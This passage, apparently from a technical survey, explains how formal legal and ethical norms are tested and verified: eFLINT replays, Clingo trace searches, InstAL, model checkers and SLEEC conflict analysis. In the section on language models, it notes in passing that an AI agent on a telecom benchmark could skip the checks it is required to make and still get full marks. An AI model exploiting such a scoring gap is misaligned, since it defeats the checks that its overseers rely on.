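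The original interpreter alternated between evaluating rules and adding the resulting facts to the state. If a rule required a fact to be absent, the interpreter checked only once, even if it added more facts later. In the X-ray scenario, it apparently looked for other controllers among the known users before it had derived that Amy was a user. It found none, gave control to the administrator, and did not withdraw that control after adding Amy.

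The order in which it evaluated the rules depended partly on the names of the types. Renaming the type "user" to "agent" reversed its answer on whether the administrator controlled the X-rays. A legal verdict should not depend on a type's name. The same fault could also hide a violation by wrongly deriving a permission.

To correct it, Esterhuyse and colleagues redefined eFLINT using the stable model semantics, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced in 1988. It provides a test for any proposed set of facts:

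1. Remove each rule that requires the absence of a fact in the set.
2. In the rules that remain, delete the conditions about absence, since the set satisfies them.
3. Derive everything that follows from these rules. If the result is exactly the proposed set, the set is a stable model.

In a simplified version of the example, the X-rays are a dataset and Amy controls them. Under one rule, a dataset has an outside controller if anyone except the administrator controls it. Another rule gives the administrator control of any dataset without an outside controller.

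In the original interpreter's result, both Amy and the administrator control the X-rays. Since Amy is an outside controller, the first step removes the rule about the administrator. No other rule can give the administrator control, so the third step produces a smaller set than the proposed one, and the proposed set is not stable. The set in which only Amy has control is stable, because the first step removes the same rule and the third step produces exactly that set.

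Some specifications have no stable model, such as van Binsbergen and colleagues' example of a rule that a bidder is ready if that bidder is not ready. Others have several. If a bidder becomes the auctioneer whenever there is no other auctioneer, and there are two bidders, either could be the auctioneer, so there are two stable models. In such cases, the original interpreter would return a single result without warning. Under the new semantics, replaying a trace against the first specification gives no verdict, while replaying one against the second might show a violation in one model but not the other. In either case, the drafter at least learns that the rules need repair.

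Van Binsbergen and colleagues are also exploring an alternative, the well-founded semantics, which gives every specification exactly one answer and marks problematic facts as unknown. In the auction, it would leave the auctioneer unknown but still give a definite list of bidders. That could make faulty rules easier to locate.

### How the two interpreters compare

The newer interpreter translates the specification and the scenario into the input language of Clingo, a solver for answer set programming. Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which the solver lists every stable model of a set of rules. To test the translation, Esterhuyse and colleagues ran both interpreters on 108 pairs of specifications and scenarios, using 43 different specifications. For example, one test creates and ends the same fact in a single step, and another does so in successive steps.

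The two interpreters gave different results only where a conclusion depended on the absence of a fact, as the researchers expected. This is good evidence that the translation preserves the rest of the language, but weaker evidence that the interpreters are right where their results match. The researchers based the tests on their own understanding of eFLINT and on the original interpreter's test suite, so a misconception built into both programs could have gone unnoticed.

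Unlike the original, the Clingo version can't yet stop to ask for a missing fact, and it needs the whole specification and scenario before it starts. This is a limitation for live systems, but not for hypothetical traces, which are complete before the check begins. A more serious problem for designers is that neither interpreter can report why a fact holds, so someone who is surprised to see a duty to the administrator has to work out which rule produced it.

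In artificial tests by van Binsbergen and colleagues, the Clingo version was usually much faster than the original interpreter. On long chains of derivations, it was twice as fast on the smallest input and 25 times as fast on the largest. Its lead was smaller on long scenarios with little to work out at each step, falling from 94 percent to 82 percent as the number of steps rose from 64 to 1,024. The original interpreter evaluates each state using only that state and the previous one, while Clingo receives the entire scenario as one large set of rules. The original was faster at one task, listing prime numbers, but that result depended on how the researchers wrote the rules.

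### The Dutch data-exchange platform

The main practical use of eFLINT is on the Products and Data Exchange (PDX), the Dutch platform mentioned in the first section. PDX belongs to Dutch Metropolitan Innovations (DMI), which the Dutch infrastructure ministry manages as a partnership of public bodies, companies and research institutes. The platform uses iSHARE's framework for identification and access rights. In *Dutch DMI ecosystem sets the standard for safe and trusted data sharing* (2025), iSHARE promises participants that they will always know who they share data with and on what conditions. iSHARE reports that over 100 organisations offer and obtain data through the platform.

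The norms come from the GDPR and from DMI's own rulebook. DMI-ecosysteem's *Afsprakenstelsel* (2023), an earlier version of the rulebook, contains several rules that seem easy to test with a trace. New members get access only after DMI has processed their membership fee, and members may not leave while they have unfinished contracts with other members, unless they have made further arrangements. A tester could write a trace in which an applicant requests data before paying and check that the program reports a violation. Other rules, such as the duty not to harm the partnership's interests, are much harder to test this way.

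The company Abykys develops and maintains the part of the platform that checks compliance. According to the Dutch consumer and competition regulator, ACM (2026), the company interprets existing contracts and translates them into concrete compliance checks, or defines the checks with the parties.

iSHARE describes a process in which a compliance check comes before any transaction goes through. That check happens while the platform is running. Abykys also has test scenarios, however, which it can replay without any real transaction taking place. Van Binsbergen and colleagues measured how long both interpreters took on four of them, using the 1,543-line specification that was in force on 23 April 2026. The simplest scenario had no statements at all and the most complex had 49. A statement is one line of a scenario, which either adds or removes a fact or triggers an action or event.

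The Clingo version needed 0.41 seconds for the empty scenario. The times for the other three were as follows:

| Scenario | Clingo version, reasoning only | Clingo version, total | Original interpreter, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.37 s | 0.47 s | 15.5 s |
| s₂ | 1.06 s | 1.15 s | 15.4 s |
| s₃ (49 statements) | 3.60 s | 3.71 s | 19.5 s |

The Clingo version was 33 times as fast on s₁ but only 5 times as fast on s₃, although it finished 14 to 16 seconds sooner on all three scenarios. The original interpreter therefore seems to spend most of its time on work that doesn't depend on the scenario, probably processing the specification itself. The reasoning times for the Clingo version also include writing out thousands of lines of results, so the solver may need less time than the table shows.

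Van Binsbergen and colleagues conclude that the Clingo version is fast enough for the platform. This is clearly true for checks before runtime, since nobody is waiting for the answer. It is less certain that a user would accept a delay of almost four seconds before each transaction. The researchers ran the published version of the interpreter, and they have only the developers' assurance that the platform's version is very similar.

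### What a single verdict establishes

The verdict from a replay applies to one trace under one formalisation of the norms. Branch A complies with the notification norm as Esterhuyse and colleagues wrote it. But if Amy and Dan both controlled the X-rays, the specification would give Bob a duty to each of them, and he would violate his duty to Dan by notifying only Amy, as he does in branch A. A designer could not have learned this from the first replay.

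Replaying more traces helps only to a point. At the speeds in the table, one computer could replay 10,000 traces in one to ten hours. But if ten different events are possible at each step, there are 10²⁰ traces of twenty events, so even a very large sample could miss every trace that contains a violation.

Branch B alone refutes the claim that an agent who performs only permitted actions will never violate a duty under these rules. No number of compliant traces like branch A could prove that claim, so a violation is more informative than a pass. But branch B does not show that Bob's software would ever behave this way, because the program accepts any events the author writes down, including ones that no real agent could produce.

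## Searching automatically for traces that break a norm

A replay tests one trace, which somebody has to think of first. In a trace search, the designer instead describes the possible events and the outcome to look for, such as a violation, and a solver tries to build a trace that leads to it. If the solver succeeds, the trace is a counterexample that nobody had to think of beforehand. If it fails, no trace up to the chosen length breaks the norm, provided the designer described the possible events correctly.

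### How the search works

A replay needs only small changes to become a search. In answer set programming, the events of a replay are facts that the tester supplies. For a search, the designer replaces them with a rule that leaves the events open, and adds a test that every solution must pass. In simplified Clingo notation:

```
1 = { happens(E,S) : possible(E,S) } :- step(S).
violation :- violated(D,S).
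:- not violation.
```

The first line makes the solver choose exactly one possible event E at each step S. The translated norms then determine the facts and duties in every state, as they do in a replay. The second line records whether any duty D is violated in any state. The third line has nothing before the ":-". In Clingo, this means the condition after it must never be true, so the solver rejects every solution without a violation. Each remaining solution is a complete trace in which somebody breaks a duty.

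*A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes a partial compliance check, which tests one interesting trace, from a full check, which tests all traces up to a given length. Their program does a partial check if the user supplies the events and a full check if the user leaves them open. The user can also fix some events and leave the rest open, for example to find everything that could go wrong after Bob opens the X-rays at step 9.

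Changing the last line of the program allows other kinds of searches. If the new line rejects traces that contain a violation and keeps those that reach a given goal, the solver produces compliant plans.

### Searching for a violation of the notification norm

Esterhuyse and colleagues used a search to test the claim that agents who take only permitted actions never violate a duty. In their model, Amy controls the X-rays, Bob controls a set of biopsies and Dan controls a dataset called "Weight". Anyone who controls a dataset is a user, and any user may open any dataset. At each step the solver chose one permitted action, either opening a dataset or sending a notice that was due. A trace could have up to 1,000 states.

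The solver found no violation, so the claim appeared to hold. But neither of the two actions makes time pass, so no deadline ever arrived. Dan could open the X-rays and ignore Amy for the rest of the trace without violating his duty. When the researchers added a rule that one instant passes with each state, the solver found counterexamples. In one, Dan opens the X-rays, never informs Amy, and violates his duty at instant 11.

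That deadline implies that Dan opened the file at instant 1, so the trace needs only about a dozen states. A search limited to ten states would have missed the violation, because a trace has to run past the deadline it tests.

Some counterexamples that such a search can return reveal faults in the specification. As written, the norm gives Amy a duty to notify herself whenever she opens her own X-rays, and she violates that duty if she doesn't. The solver could also backdate an access, because the specification doesn't tie the recorded time to the clock. A person writing test traces would probably not think of either case.

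Esterhuyse and colleagues left evaluation of the search for later work and gave no running times. Their example shows that the method works on a small specification, but not how well it works on a large one such as the Dutch platform's.

### Claims that hold for an empty reason

A claim is vacuously true if it holds only because the situation it is about never arises. "Nobody misses a deadline" is vacuously true in a model where no deadline arrives. The solver finds no counterexample to a true claim, whether or not it is vacuous, so its output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

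A search can also find nothing because the rules allow no traces at all. The choice rule requires one event at every step, so if no event is possible in a state, the solver rejects every trace that passes through that state. If it rejects all traces, any claim appears to hold, including two claims that contradict each other. The program that Esterhuyse and colleagues print seems to have this flaw, because it requires an action in every state but allows one only if another state follows, and no state follows the last one. They report counterexamples, so they presumably ran a different program.

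A designer can guard against empty results by first searching for traces that should exist. Without the last line of the program, the solver should return at least one trace. It should also find a trace in which Bob acquires a duty, one in which he fulfils it, and one in which a deadline passes. In the eFLINT example, the search for a passing deadline would have failed, revealing that the clock had stopped.

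### InstAL

InstAL, the Institutional Action Language, began as a tool for this kind of search. Cliffe first described it in full in a 2007 dissertation at the University of Bath (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016, *InstAL*). An "institution" in InstAL is a set of rules that governs a group of agents, such as the rules of a tender for a building contract.

The language separates what happens from what it means under the rules. An external event is something observable, such as a program opening a file. A generation rule specifies when it counts as an institutional event, such as an access. A consequence rule then specifies which facts the institutional event starts or ends. Leaving out the lines about permission and power, the notification norm would look roughly like this:

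```
openFile(User, Data) generates access(User, Data)
    if registered(User);

access(User, Data) initiates
    obl(notify(User, Owner), timeUp(User, Data), lateNotice(User, Owner))
    if controls(Owner, Data);
```

The obligation consists of the event that must happen, the deadline event, and the violation that occurs if the deadline comes first. If the drafters decide that a nightly backup also counts as an access, they add one more generation rule and leave the obligation unchanged.

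InstAL numbers its steps but has no seconds or days, so the modeller has to name an event that marks the end of a period, here "timeUp". Padget and colleagues admit that this can frustrate modellers at first, but argue that it makes them identify the events that matter. Modellers can also easily repeat the mistake of leaving "timeUp" out of the possible events, and a search will then find no late notices.

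A compiler translates the specification into an answer set program. At design time, developers give the solver a number of steps and a query, and it generates every trace that fits. In a running system, software passes the program one observed event at a time, gets back the single state that follows, and tells the agents about any new obligations. Both uses rely on the same specification, so nobody has to maintain a second version of the rules that might become inconsistent with the first.

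Padget and colleagues model the tender as four linked institutions, for publication, review, decision and notification. They show parts of one trace, in which Alice's bid for a building wins and Bob's loses. They say the solver could also generate all possible orders of events, which would prove the specification correct up to the length of the trace but might take a lot of computation. They also say this would verify the model against every sequence that might occur in a live system, but it would cover only sequences within the length limit.

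### Checking rules against higher rules

Laws and contracts often have to comply with other rules. An EU directive, for instance, requires member states to impose certain obligations on companies. King and colleagues extended InstAL to norms about norms, so that a trace can show whether one institution's rules comply with those of the institution above it.

The 2015 paper by King and colleagues gives the example of a contract that obliges someone to photograph weather damage on request. The photographer's policy forbids contracts that impose a duty to take a photograph before they have accepted the request, or that oblige them to reveal their location while they are somewhere sensitive. In the test trace, the client asks for a photograph, the photographer enters a sensitive street, and the client asks where the photographer is. The contract breaks the policy twice. A learning program then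 used these violations to propose amendments, such as starting the duty to take a photograph only after the photographer has accepted.

*Automated Multi-level Governance Compliance Checking* (King, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) applies the method to a real dispute. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required member states to make communications providers store metadata, such as the time and place of a phone call. The UK implemented it in 2009. In 2014 the European Court of Justice annulled the directive because it breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The researchers formalised the UK regulations, the directive and the charter, and ran all three on one hypothetical trace of 17 events. In the trace, a provider stores the metadata of a user named Ada, a police officer requests it, and Ada consents to the storage only afterwards.

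The UK regulations complied with the directive. They forbade deleting the data before 12 months and required its deletion before 13, while the directive allowed any period from 6 to 24 months. The directive, however, did not comply with the charter. The program reached this result through a chain of rules about what counts as what:

1. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data.
2. Storing personal data without the person's consent counts as processing it without consent.
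3. Obliging someone to process data without consent counts as unfair data processing.
4. The charter prohibits unfair data processing.

Before Ada consented, the directive violated this prohibition and three others, on privacy, data protection and oversight by an independent authority. When she used the service again after consenting, the directive violated only the other three. Whether one law complies with another can therefore depend on the events in the trace, which is a reason to search many traces instead of replaying one.

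One trace is enough to show that the directive breaks the charter, but the UK regulations might have failed on a different trace. The researchers wrote the court's interpretation of the charter into the rules, so the program's agreement with the court is not independent evidence that the method works. They also proved that the program gives exactly the results their formal definitions require, which rules out errors in translating the definitions into code but not misreadings of the law.

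### Model checking with nuXmv and NorMC

Model checkers can cover runs of any length, including runs that never end, whereas an answer set search stops at a fixed length. *Formal Verification for Node-Based Visual Scripts Using Symbolic Model Checking* (2021) illustrates this with a switch that can start on or off. If it is on, it goes off at the next step, and once off, it stays off. The model checker NuSMV checks whether the switch will always come on again at some point, and reports that this is false because the switch can stay off forever. No recording of the switch could prove this, however long it was, because the switch might still come on after the recording ends. The model checker can prove it from the rules that govern how the switch changes.

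In the same way, a model checker can show that an agent violates an obligation with no deadline by finding a loop that the agent can repeat forever without fulfilling the obligation. No finite trace can show such a violation.

NuSMV's successor, nuXmv, checks contracts written in Symboleo, the contract language from Ottawa. It takes a condition on the initial states, conditions on the steps between states, and a property in LTL or in CTL, a related logic that can also express that some run, or every run, from a given state has a property, according to *Contract Based Program Models for Software Model Checking* (2025). *Specification and analysis of legal contracts with Symboleo* (Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues, 2022) describes one tool that tests whether a contract matches what the parties expect and another that checks properties in temporal logic. Amyot, Parvizimosaed and colleagues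 measured the second tool's performance while varying the number of obligations and powers and the links between them, using figures from real contracts. They conclude that it can handle contracts of realistic size. Like an InstAL specification, a Symboleo contract can also be used after it has been checked. Software can turn it into a smart contract, a program that carries out the contract's terms on a shared ledger, according to *A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (2025).

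An experimental model checker for eFLINT also used nuXmv in 2022, but Esterhuyse and colleagues chose Clingo, where a fact is true only if some rule supports it. In nuXmv, a fact that no condition mentions can be either true or false, so a translator who forgot to specify that duties arise only from accesses could get a "counterexample" in which Bob violates a duty that no access created.

NorMC takes a finite set of states, the possible moves between them, the agent who makes each move, and a list of forbidden moves. To test what happens if certain agents comply, it deletes their forbidden moves and leaves everyone else's. Users can check which agents have to obey the norms for the system to reach its goal, or how many can disobey before the system fails. The model has no built-in deadlines or repair duties, so the modeller would have to store Bob's remaining time in the states.

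In *NORMC* (2012), Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes tested the NorMC program on a published example about four researchers at a conference who share a printer, two scanners and three computers. The model has 62,500 states and 470,596 moves. The first researcher needs the printer and a computer, the second needs the printer and a scanner, and the third needs a scanner and a computer. The original paper claimed that if these three obeyed a rule to free their equipment after getting everything they needed, all four would keep getting what they needed. NorMC found no state in which this was true. In the trace that disproves it, the second researcher keeps swapping the printer for a scanner and back, while the first and third pick up computers and put them down again. After eight moves everything is back where it started, so the cycle can repeat forever. Adding a rule against giving up equipment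 too early made the claim true.

The three approaches compare as follows:

| Tool | What it takes in | What a clean result covers | How it reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo, for eFLINT and InstAL | Norms, possible events and a maximum length | Every trace up to that length | A complete trace with the violation |
| nuXmv, for Symboleo | A model of the contract and a property in LTL or CTL | Every run of the model, of any length | "False", with a run that breaks the property |
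| NorMC | States, moves, forbidden moves and a formula | Every run of the model, of any length | The starting state is missing from the list of states where the formula is true |

nuXmv and NorMC give a stronger guarantee, but the designer must either describe the system with a finite number of states or, with nuXmv, use infinite-state methods that may never finish. For finding mistakes in a draft, Clingo's complete traces are often more useful than a guarantee about endless runs.

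### How fast the search grows

If ten events are possible at each step, there are ten billion ten-step traces, and one computer would take about 160 years to replay them all at half a second each. The eFLINT search had far more possible traces. Three users could each open three datasets, which gives nine possible actions per step, not counting notices, and more than 10⁹⁰⁰ sequences over 1,000 states.

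Solvers can manage such searches because they can rule out many traces without building each one. Suppose Clingo is searching for twelve-step traces in which Bob violates the duty created by his first access. It tries an access at step 1 and a notice to Amy at step 2. The notice ends the duty, so no continuation can contain the violation, and Clingo rejects all ten billion ways to fill the remaining ten steps at once. It also records the choices that caused the failure and avoids that combination in the rest of the search.

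Model checkers save work by examining states instead of sequences. If two sequences of events lead to the same state, whatever can happen next is the same for both, so the program needs to examine that state only once. That is how NorMC could handle endless runs by examining 62,500 states. Symbolic model checkers such as NuSMV go further by using logical formulas to represent whole sets of states. The formula "Bob owes Amy a notice" covers every state in which he does, whatever Dan is doing.

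These methods help in many cases but not in the worst ones. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. If each user-dataset pair can be in twelve conditions, nine pairs have over five billion combinations. In answer set programming, the solver also has to write out a copy of the rules for each step before it starts searching. King and colleagues calculated in 2017 that norms about norms make the program grow exponentially with the depth of nesting.

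The designer can reduce the search by asking a narrower question. If a trace is missing only three events, and ten events are possible at each gap, there are only 1,000 traces to check. Finding one counterexample also takes much less computation than finding all of them, and one is usually enough to start correcting the rules.

### When a bounded result covers every length

A search that finds no violation in traces of up to 1,000 states doesn't rule out one in a trace of 1,001. But if the model has a finite number of states, searching all traces up to a large enough length rules out violations at every length. A trace with more states than the model has must visit some state twice, and cutting out everything between the two visits leaves a shorter trace that ends in the same state. So any state that can be reached can be reached without repeating a state.

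A model with Bob, one dataset and at most one duty at a time has twelve states, because Bob either has no duty, has between one and ten steps left, or is overdue. A trace that never repeats a state contains at most eleven events, so searching traces of up to eleven events is enough to determine whether a trace of any length can break the norm. A shorter search would miss the violation, which takes one access and ten steps of time.

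The argument works only if states can repeat. In the eFLINT example they can't, because each state contains a growing list of elapsed instants. A designer who wants a result for traces of all lengths should store the time remaining until each deadline, as in the twelve-state model, instead of the absolute time.

For large models, it is infeasible to search traces with as many steps as the model has states. NorMC instead works backwards. To check whether a violation is possible, it can start with the set of states that contain a violation, add every state that leads into the set in one move, and repeat until there are no more states to add. If the final set doesn't include the starting state, no trace of any length reaches a violation.

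Another method is induction, in which the designer shows that a claim is true at the start and that no single event can make it false. For example, nobody in the eFLINT model has a duty to notify without having opened a dataset, because opening a dataset is the only action that creates such a duty. The solver checks only one step, but from every state in which the claim is true, including states that no real trace reaches. It may therefore raise false alarms, and the designer then has to add claims that exclude the unreachable states.

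Proof by deduction can also cover unlimited data, such as a payment of any amount. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) translates contracts from the language Stipula into Java with logical annotations, and a program called KeY then tries to prove their properties for all valid inputs. In tests on four contracts, including a licence, KeY proved general properties without human help, for example that the contract always distributes its assets safely. Somebody would have to write an annotation by hand for a property specific to one contract, such as Bob's duty to notify Amy.

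## Checking the formal norms against the source text and against each other

Replays, searches and model checkers test compliance with the formal norms, but they don't test whether those norms match the source text. If a drafter types a hundred time steps instead of ten, a model checker may prove that Bob's software always notifies Amy in time, but by a deadline nobody agreed to. A thorough check makes such a mistake worse, because people trust the result more. To catch it, someone has to compare the formal norms with the source text, and a program can help. A program can also do most of the work of finding rules that contradict or repeat each other, or that leave a gap.

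### From the text to the formal norm

Roshankish and Fornara set out a procedure for people who translate norms by hand. The drafter first identifies the type of norm in the text and checks whether the chosen language can express that type. ODRL cannot express the notification norm, for example, because it cannot calculate the deadline. Next, the drafter finds or defines terms for the event that activates the norm, the action it regulates and the event that ends the time allowed. Finally, the drafter decides whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition.

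Most of the work is defining the terms that the norms use. Roshankish and Fornara define a class of events for entering the Milan traffic zone, with properties for the vehicle and its owner. Similarly, a dataset access event would need properties for the user, the dataset and the time, and a notice event would need properties for the sender, the recipient and the access it concerns.

Sometimes the source is a principle, such as respect for autonomy, which mentions no events. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users can turn such a principle into a rule. They choose something observable to stand in for the principle, find an agent capability that can detect it, and write a rule about that capability. For a robot that assists someone at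 home, the person's assent stands in for autonomy, and voice recognition detects assent. The resulting rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

Each substitution can lose part of the principle's meaning. For example, an unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would treat their silence as a refusal. This rule follows from the chosen stand-in but no longer serves the principle's purpose.

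### Test traces with agreed verdicts

A drafter can test a formal norm much as a programmer tests code. People who know the source text agree on the right verdict for some short traces, without looking at the formal version, and a program then replays the traces. For the notification norm, with Bob opening the X-rays at step 9 in the first four cases, the tests might be:

| What happens | Agreed verdict | Mistake it would reveal |
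|---|---|---|
| Bob notifies Amy at step 19 | Complies | The time limit excludes its last step |
| Bob notifies Amy at step 20 | Violation | The time limit is a step too long |
| Bob opens the file again at step 12 and sends one notice, about the first access | Violation after step 22 | One notice ends every duty |
| Amy and Dan both control the X-rays, and Bob notifies only Amy | Violation towards Dan | Each access creates only one duty |
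| Amy opens her own X-rays and sends nothing | Complies | Controllers must notify themselves |

The eFLINT version by Esterhuyse and colleagues would fail the last test. The first two tests are useful because they fall on either side of the deadline, where formal versions of the same sentence most often differ.

The drafter has to take the expected verdict for each trace from the source text, because tests whose verdicts come from running the program only compare the program with itself. If two lawyers disagree about a trace, the text is unclear, and the drafter learns this before committing to one reading. The drafter can also replay the traces after every change to the rules to see whether any earlier verdict has changed.

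### Language models as translators

Language models can write the first draft of a formal norm, as in the eFLINT editor that van Binsbergen and colleagues describe. The quality of these drafts is hard to measure because two formal versions can look different and mean the same thing. A common method is to translate a case and a yes-or-no question about it into the formal language and check whether a solver gives the right answer, but this requires a language with a solver. Sileno and Marino propose a test for languages without one in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*. A model translates a text into the formal language, back into English, and then into the formal language again. If nothing is lost, the English version should mean the same as the original text, and the two formal versions should match.

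In 2025 they ran this test with four OpenAI models on 48 simple scenarios. The target languages were ODRL and DCPL, a notation for norms from the University of Amsterdam. The prompts described the language and gave some examples. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the English texts scored between 0.78 and 0.83 for DCPL and between 0.58 and 0.75 for ODRL. The two formal versions matched less well, with overall scores from 0.34 to 0.60 for DCPL and from 0.36 to 0.49 for ODRL.

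The ODRL results are more worrying because a policy can look correct and pass a syntax check even though its content has changed. The models reproduced the structure of a policy almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.94, but scored only 0.36 to 0.51 on the values inside it. Better formal consistency did not bring better fidelity. When gpt-5-mini received only the description of ODRL, without examples, its formal versions matched much better than with no help (up by 0.41), but the English texts matched less well (down by 0.20).

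These scores measure similarity, not error rates. A harmless rewording lowers the score, while a model that makes the same mistake in both directions can score well. The measure for the English texts compares their general meaning, so "must notify" and "must not notify" score as quite similar. Stronger models have also appeared since. Measuring the error rate would require comparing the translated norms with lawyers' verdicts on the same cases, as in the table of tests above.

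*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy, such as a telecom company's rulebook for its service agents, into programs that check an agent's work. The model extracts the rules and writes a program for each. In a stricter variant, it first writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then the checking programs, and finally a proof that each program agrees with its rule in the specification on every input. A person then needs to review only the specification. In the telecom domain of a benchmark for agents, a small model completed 87 percent of tasks with feedback from the checks, compared with 32 percent without it.

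That is strong evidence that the generated checks are useful, but it measures whether tasks were completed, not whether the rules were translated correctly. For example, Bhat and colleagues note that one of the benchmark's rules lists checks the agent must carry out before changing a customer's data plan, but the benchmark scores only whether the agent makes the right change. An agent could skip the checks and still get full marks. The Lean proof doesn't test the translation either, because it begins at the specification. If the model mistranslated the rulebook, the proof would still show that the programs match the incorrect specification.

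### Review clause by clause

Someone has to read the formal norms next to the source text. A reviewer can list beside each clause the norms that implement it, which shows any clauses the drafter left out. The reviewer can then look for the clause behind each norm, which shows any norms the drafter invented.

The Normative Requirements Repository's *AutoCar (Autonomous Car)*, a published set of rules for a self-driving car, contains a mistake that such a review can find. Before setting off, the car must display an alert if it is *not* the case that the door is closed *or* the seat belt is on *or* there is a destination. As written, the alert appears only when all three conditions fail, so a car with an open door and a fastened belt would not show it. The drafters' list of dangers treats the failure of any one condition as unsafe, and they later added a rule that displays an error if any condition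 fails and the user has not agreed to drive.

### The SLEEC language

The car's rules are in SLEEC, a language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant for. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, designed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred its wording to the if-then-else of ordinary programming. A version of the notification norm would be:

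```
when DataAccessed
then { ControllerNotified within 10 minutes
       otherwise AccessRevoked }
unless accessedByController
```

Names that start with a capital letter are events, and those that start with a small letter are measures, which are facts the agent can look up at any time. "Otherwise" gives a second response if the agent misses the deadline, and "unless" gives an exception. An exception can have its own response, and if several exceptions apply, the last one counts. For example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. A second exception removes both duties if the temperature is above 35 degrees.

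SLEEC's simplicity limits what its rules can express. Events carry no data, so the rule above cannot distinguish a notice to Amy from one to Dan, and a single notice at minute 15 would satisfy the duties created by the accesses at minutes 9 and 12. The experts who tried the language could not require two events in one response or ban an event permanently, and they had to replace phrases like "in a few minutes" with numbers.

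Some drafters work around the limits and end up with a rule that means something else. The self-driving car must stop at a red light "unless" the light is not red, and a comment next to the rule explains that "unless" stands for "until". But the exception depends on the light at the moment the rule takes effect, when it has to be red, so the exception can never apply. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention that a tool can look for unreachable responses, which would catch this mistake.

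### Four faults in a set of rules

Even if every rule matches its clause, the rules may conflict, meaning that in some situation the agent cannot obey them all. Besides the rule about people on the floor, the care robot has a rule that it must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose someone falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1. The smoke alarm rule requires a call by minute 3, but the other rule forbids one before minute 4, so the robot cannot obey both.

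Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the robot then has to respect a refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for fires would have kept the original protection. Their explanation also describes the original ban as lasting three minutes, while the formal rule sets it at four. Comparing the rules with each other would not reveal this mistake, because they conflict whether the ban lasts three minutes or four.

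A rule is redundant if the others already guarantee it. For example, a robot might have to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and also within 20 minutes of the same request. Opening them at minute 25 obeys the 30-minute rule and breaks the 20-minute rule, but no trace can obey the 20-minute rule and break the 30-minute rule, so the 30-minute rule is redundant. Redundancy does no harm until someone updates one rule and forgets the other.

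Rules are insufficient if an agent can obey them all and still do something the designers want to prevent. One of the self-driving car's rules bans recording people without their consent when the system becomes ready, and another requires the car to drive once the user agrees. In a trace that satisfies both, the system becomes ready at minute 0 and records nobody. At minute 1, the car drives off and starts recording people without their consent.

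The car's designers first added a ban on recording when the car drives. Later they added twelve more, for events such as changing lanes and slowing down. Two of the twelve repeat existing rules. The rules also still allow the car to record during a drive. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives SLEEC a semantics in which a ban without a time limit covers only the instant at which the rule takes effect. The car could therefore drive off at minute 1 and start recording at minute 2 without breaking any of the rules. The designers described the unwanted behaviour in the same way, as recording at the instant of an event, so a check against their description would not find this trace.

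Over-restriction is the opposite fault, in which the rules prevent something the system is meant to do. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Its designers also want it to stay with the user for at least 30 minutes after a fall. In the longest trace the rules allow, the robot calls at minute 10 and leaves at minute 25, five minutes too early. The rule about assent is also over-restrictive, because it stops the robot from calling support for an unconscious person in the first four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues correct it by applying the ban only to responsive people. The robot then needs a new ability to check for responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

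### Checking the whole set at once

Feng and colleagues test for these faults with a satisfiability checker, a program that determines whether some set of values makes a formula true. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates each rule into logic. The 30-minute curtain rule becomes: for every request at a time t, there is an opening at some time between t and t + 30. The times are unknown numbers that the checker solves for, so it does not have to step through every minute. Most of the faults then come down to whether a certain trace exists:

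| Fault | The checker looks for a trace that | Fault present if |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that can never apply without a violation | obeys every rule and activates this one | there is none |
| Redundancy | obeys the other rules and breaks this one | there is none |
| Insufficiency | obeys every rule and contains the unwanted behaviour | there is one |
| Over-restriction | obeys every rule and contains the desired behaviour | there is none |

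If the trace exists, the tool displays it. If not, the checker produces a proof, and the tool highlights the phrases in the rules that the proof depends on. A user can see, for instance, that two time limits conflict and that the exceptions are not involved. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that the lawyers, philosophers and others who write such rules may lack technical training.

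Conflicts that arise only in some situations are harder to find. The checker must find a trace up to some moment that has no acceptable continuation, and it can't try every continuation because there are infinitely many. Feng and colleagues use the fact that every time limit in SLEEC is an unbroken interval. Their tool looks for an action that the agent must perform within some interval but that is banned throughout it, as with the call between minutes 1 and 3. Every conflict the tool reports is real, but it can miss conflicts in which no ban blocks the response directly.

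### Checking two rules at a time

Getir Yaman and colleagues compare rules in pairs. They translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a notation for systems that run side by side, where the event "tock" marks the passing of one second. The two processes run together, and an event that both rules mention can happen only when both processes allow it. The model checker FDR then searches for a state in which no further event can happen, or only tock can.

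For example, two of the firefighting drone's rules can conflict. If its battery becomes critical and the temperature is below 25 degrees, the drone must return home within a minute. After it sounds its alarm, it must not return home for five minutes. FDR's counterexample starts with a critical battery at 20 degrees. Thirteen seconds pass, the alarm sounds, and 47 more seconds pass. The drone must now return home, but the alarm rule still forbids it, so the two processes are stuck.

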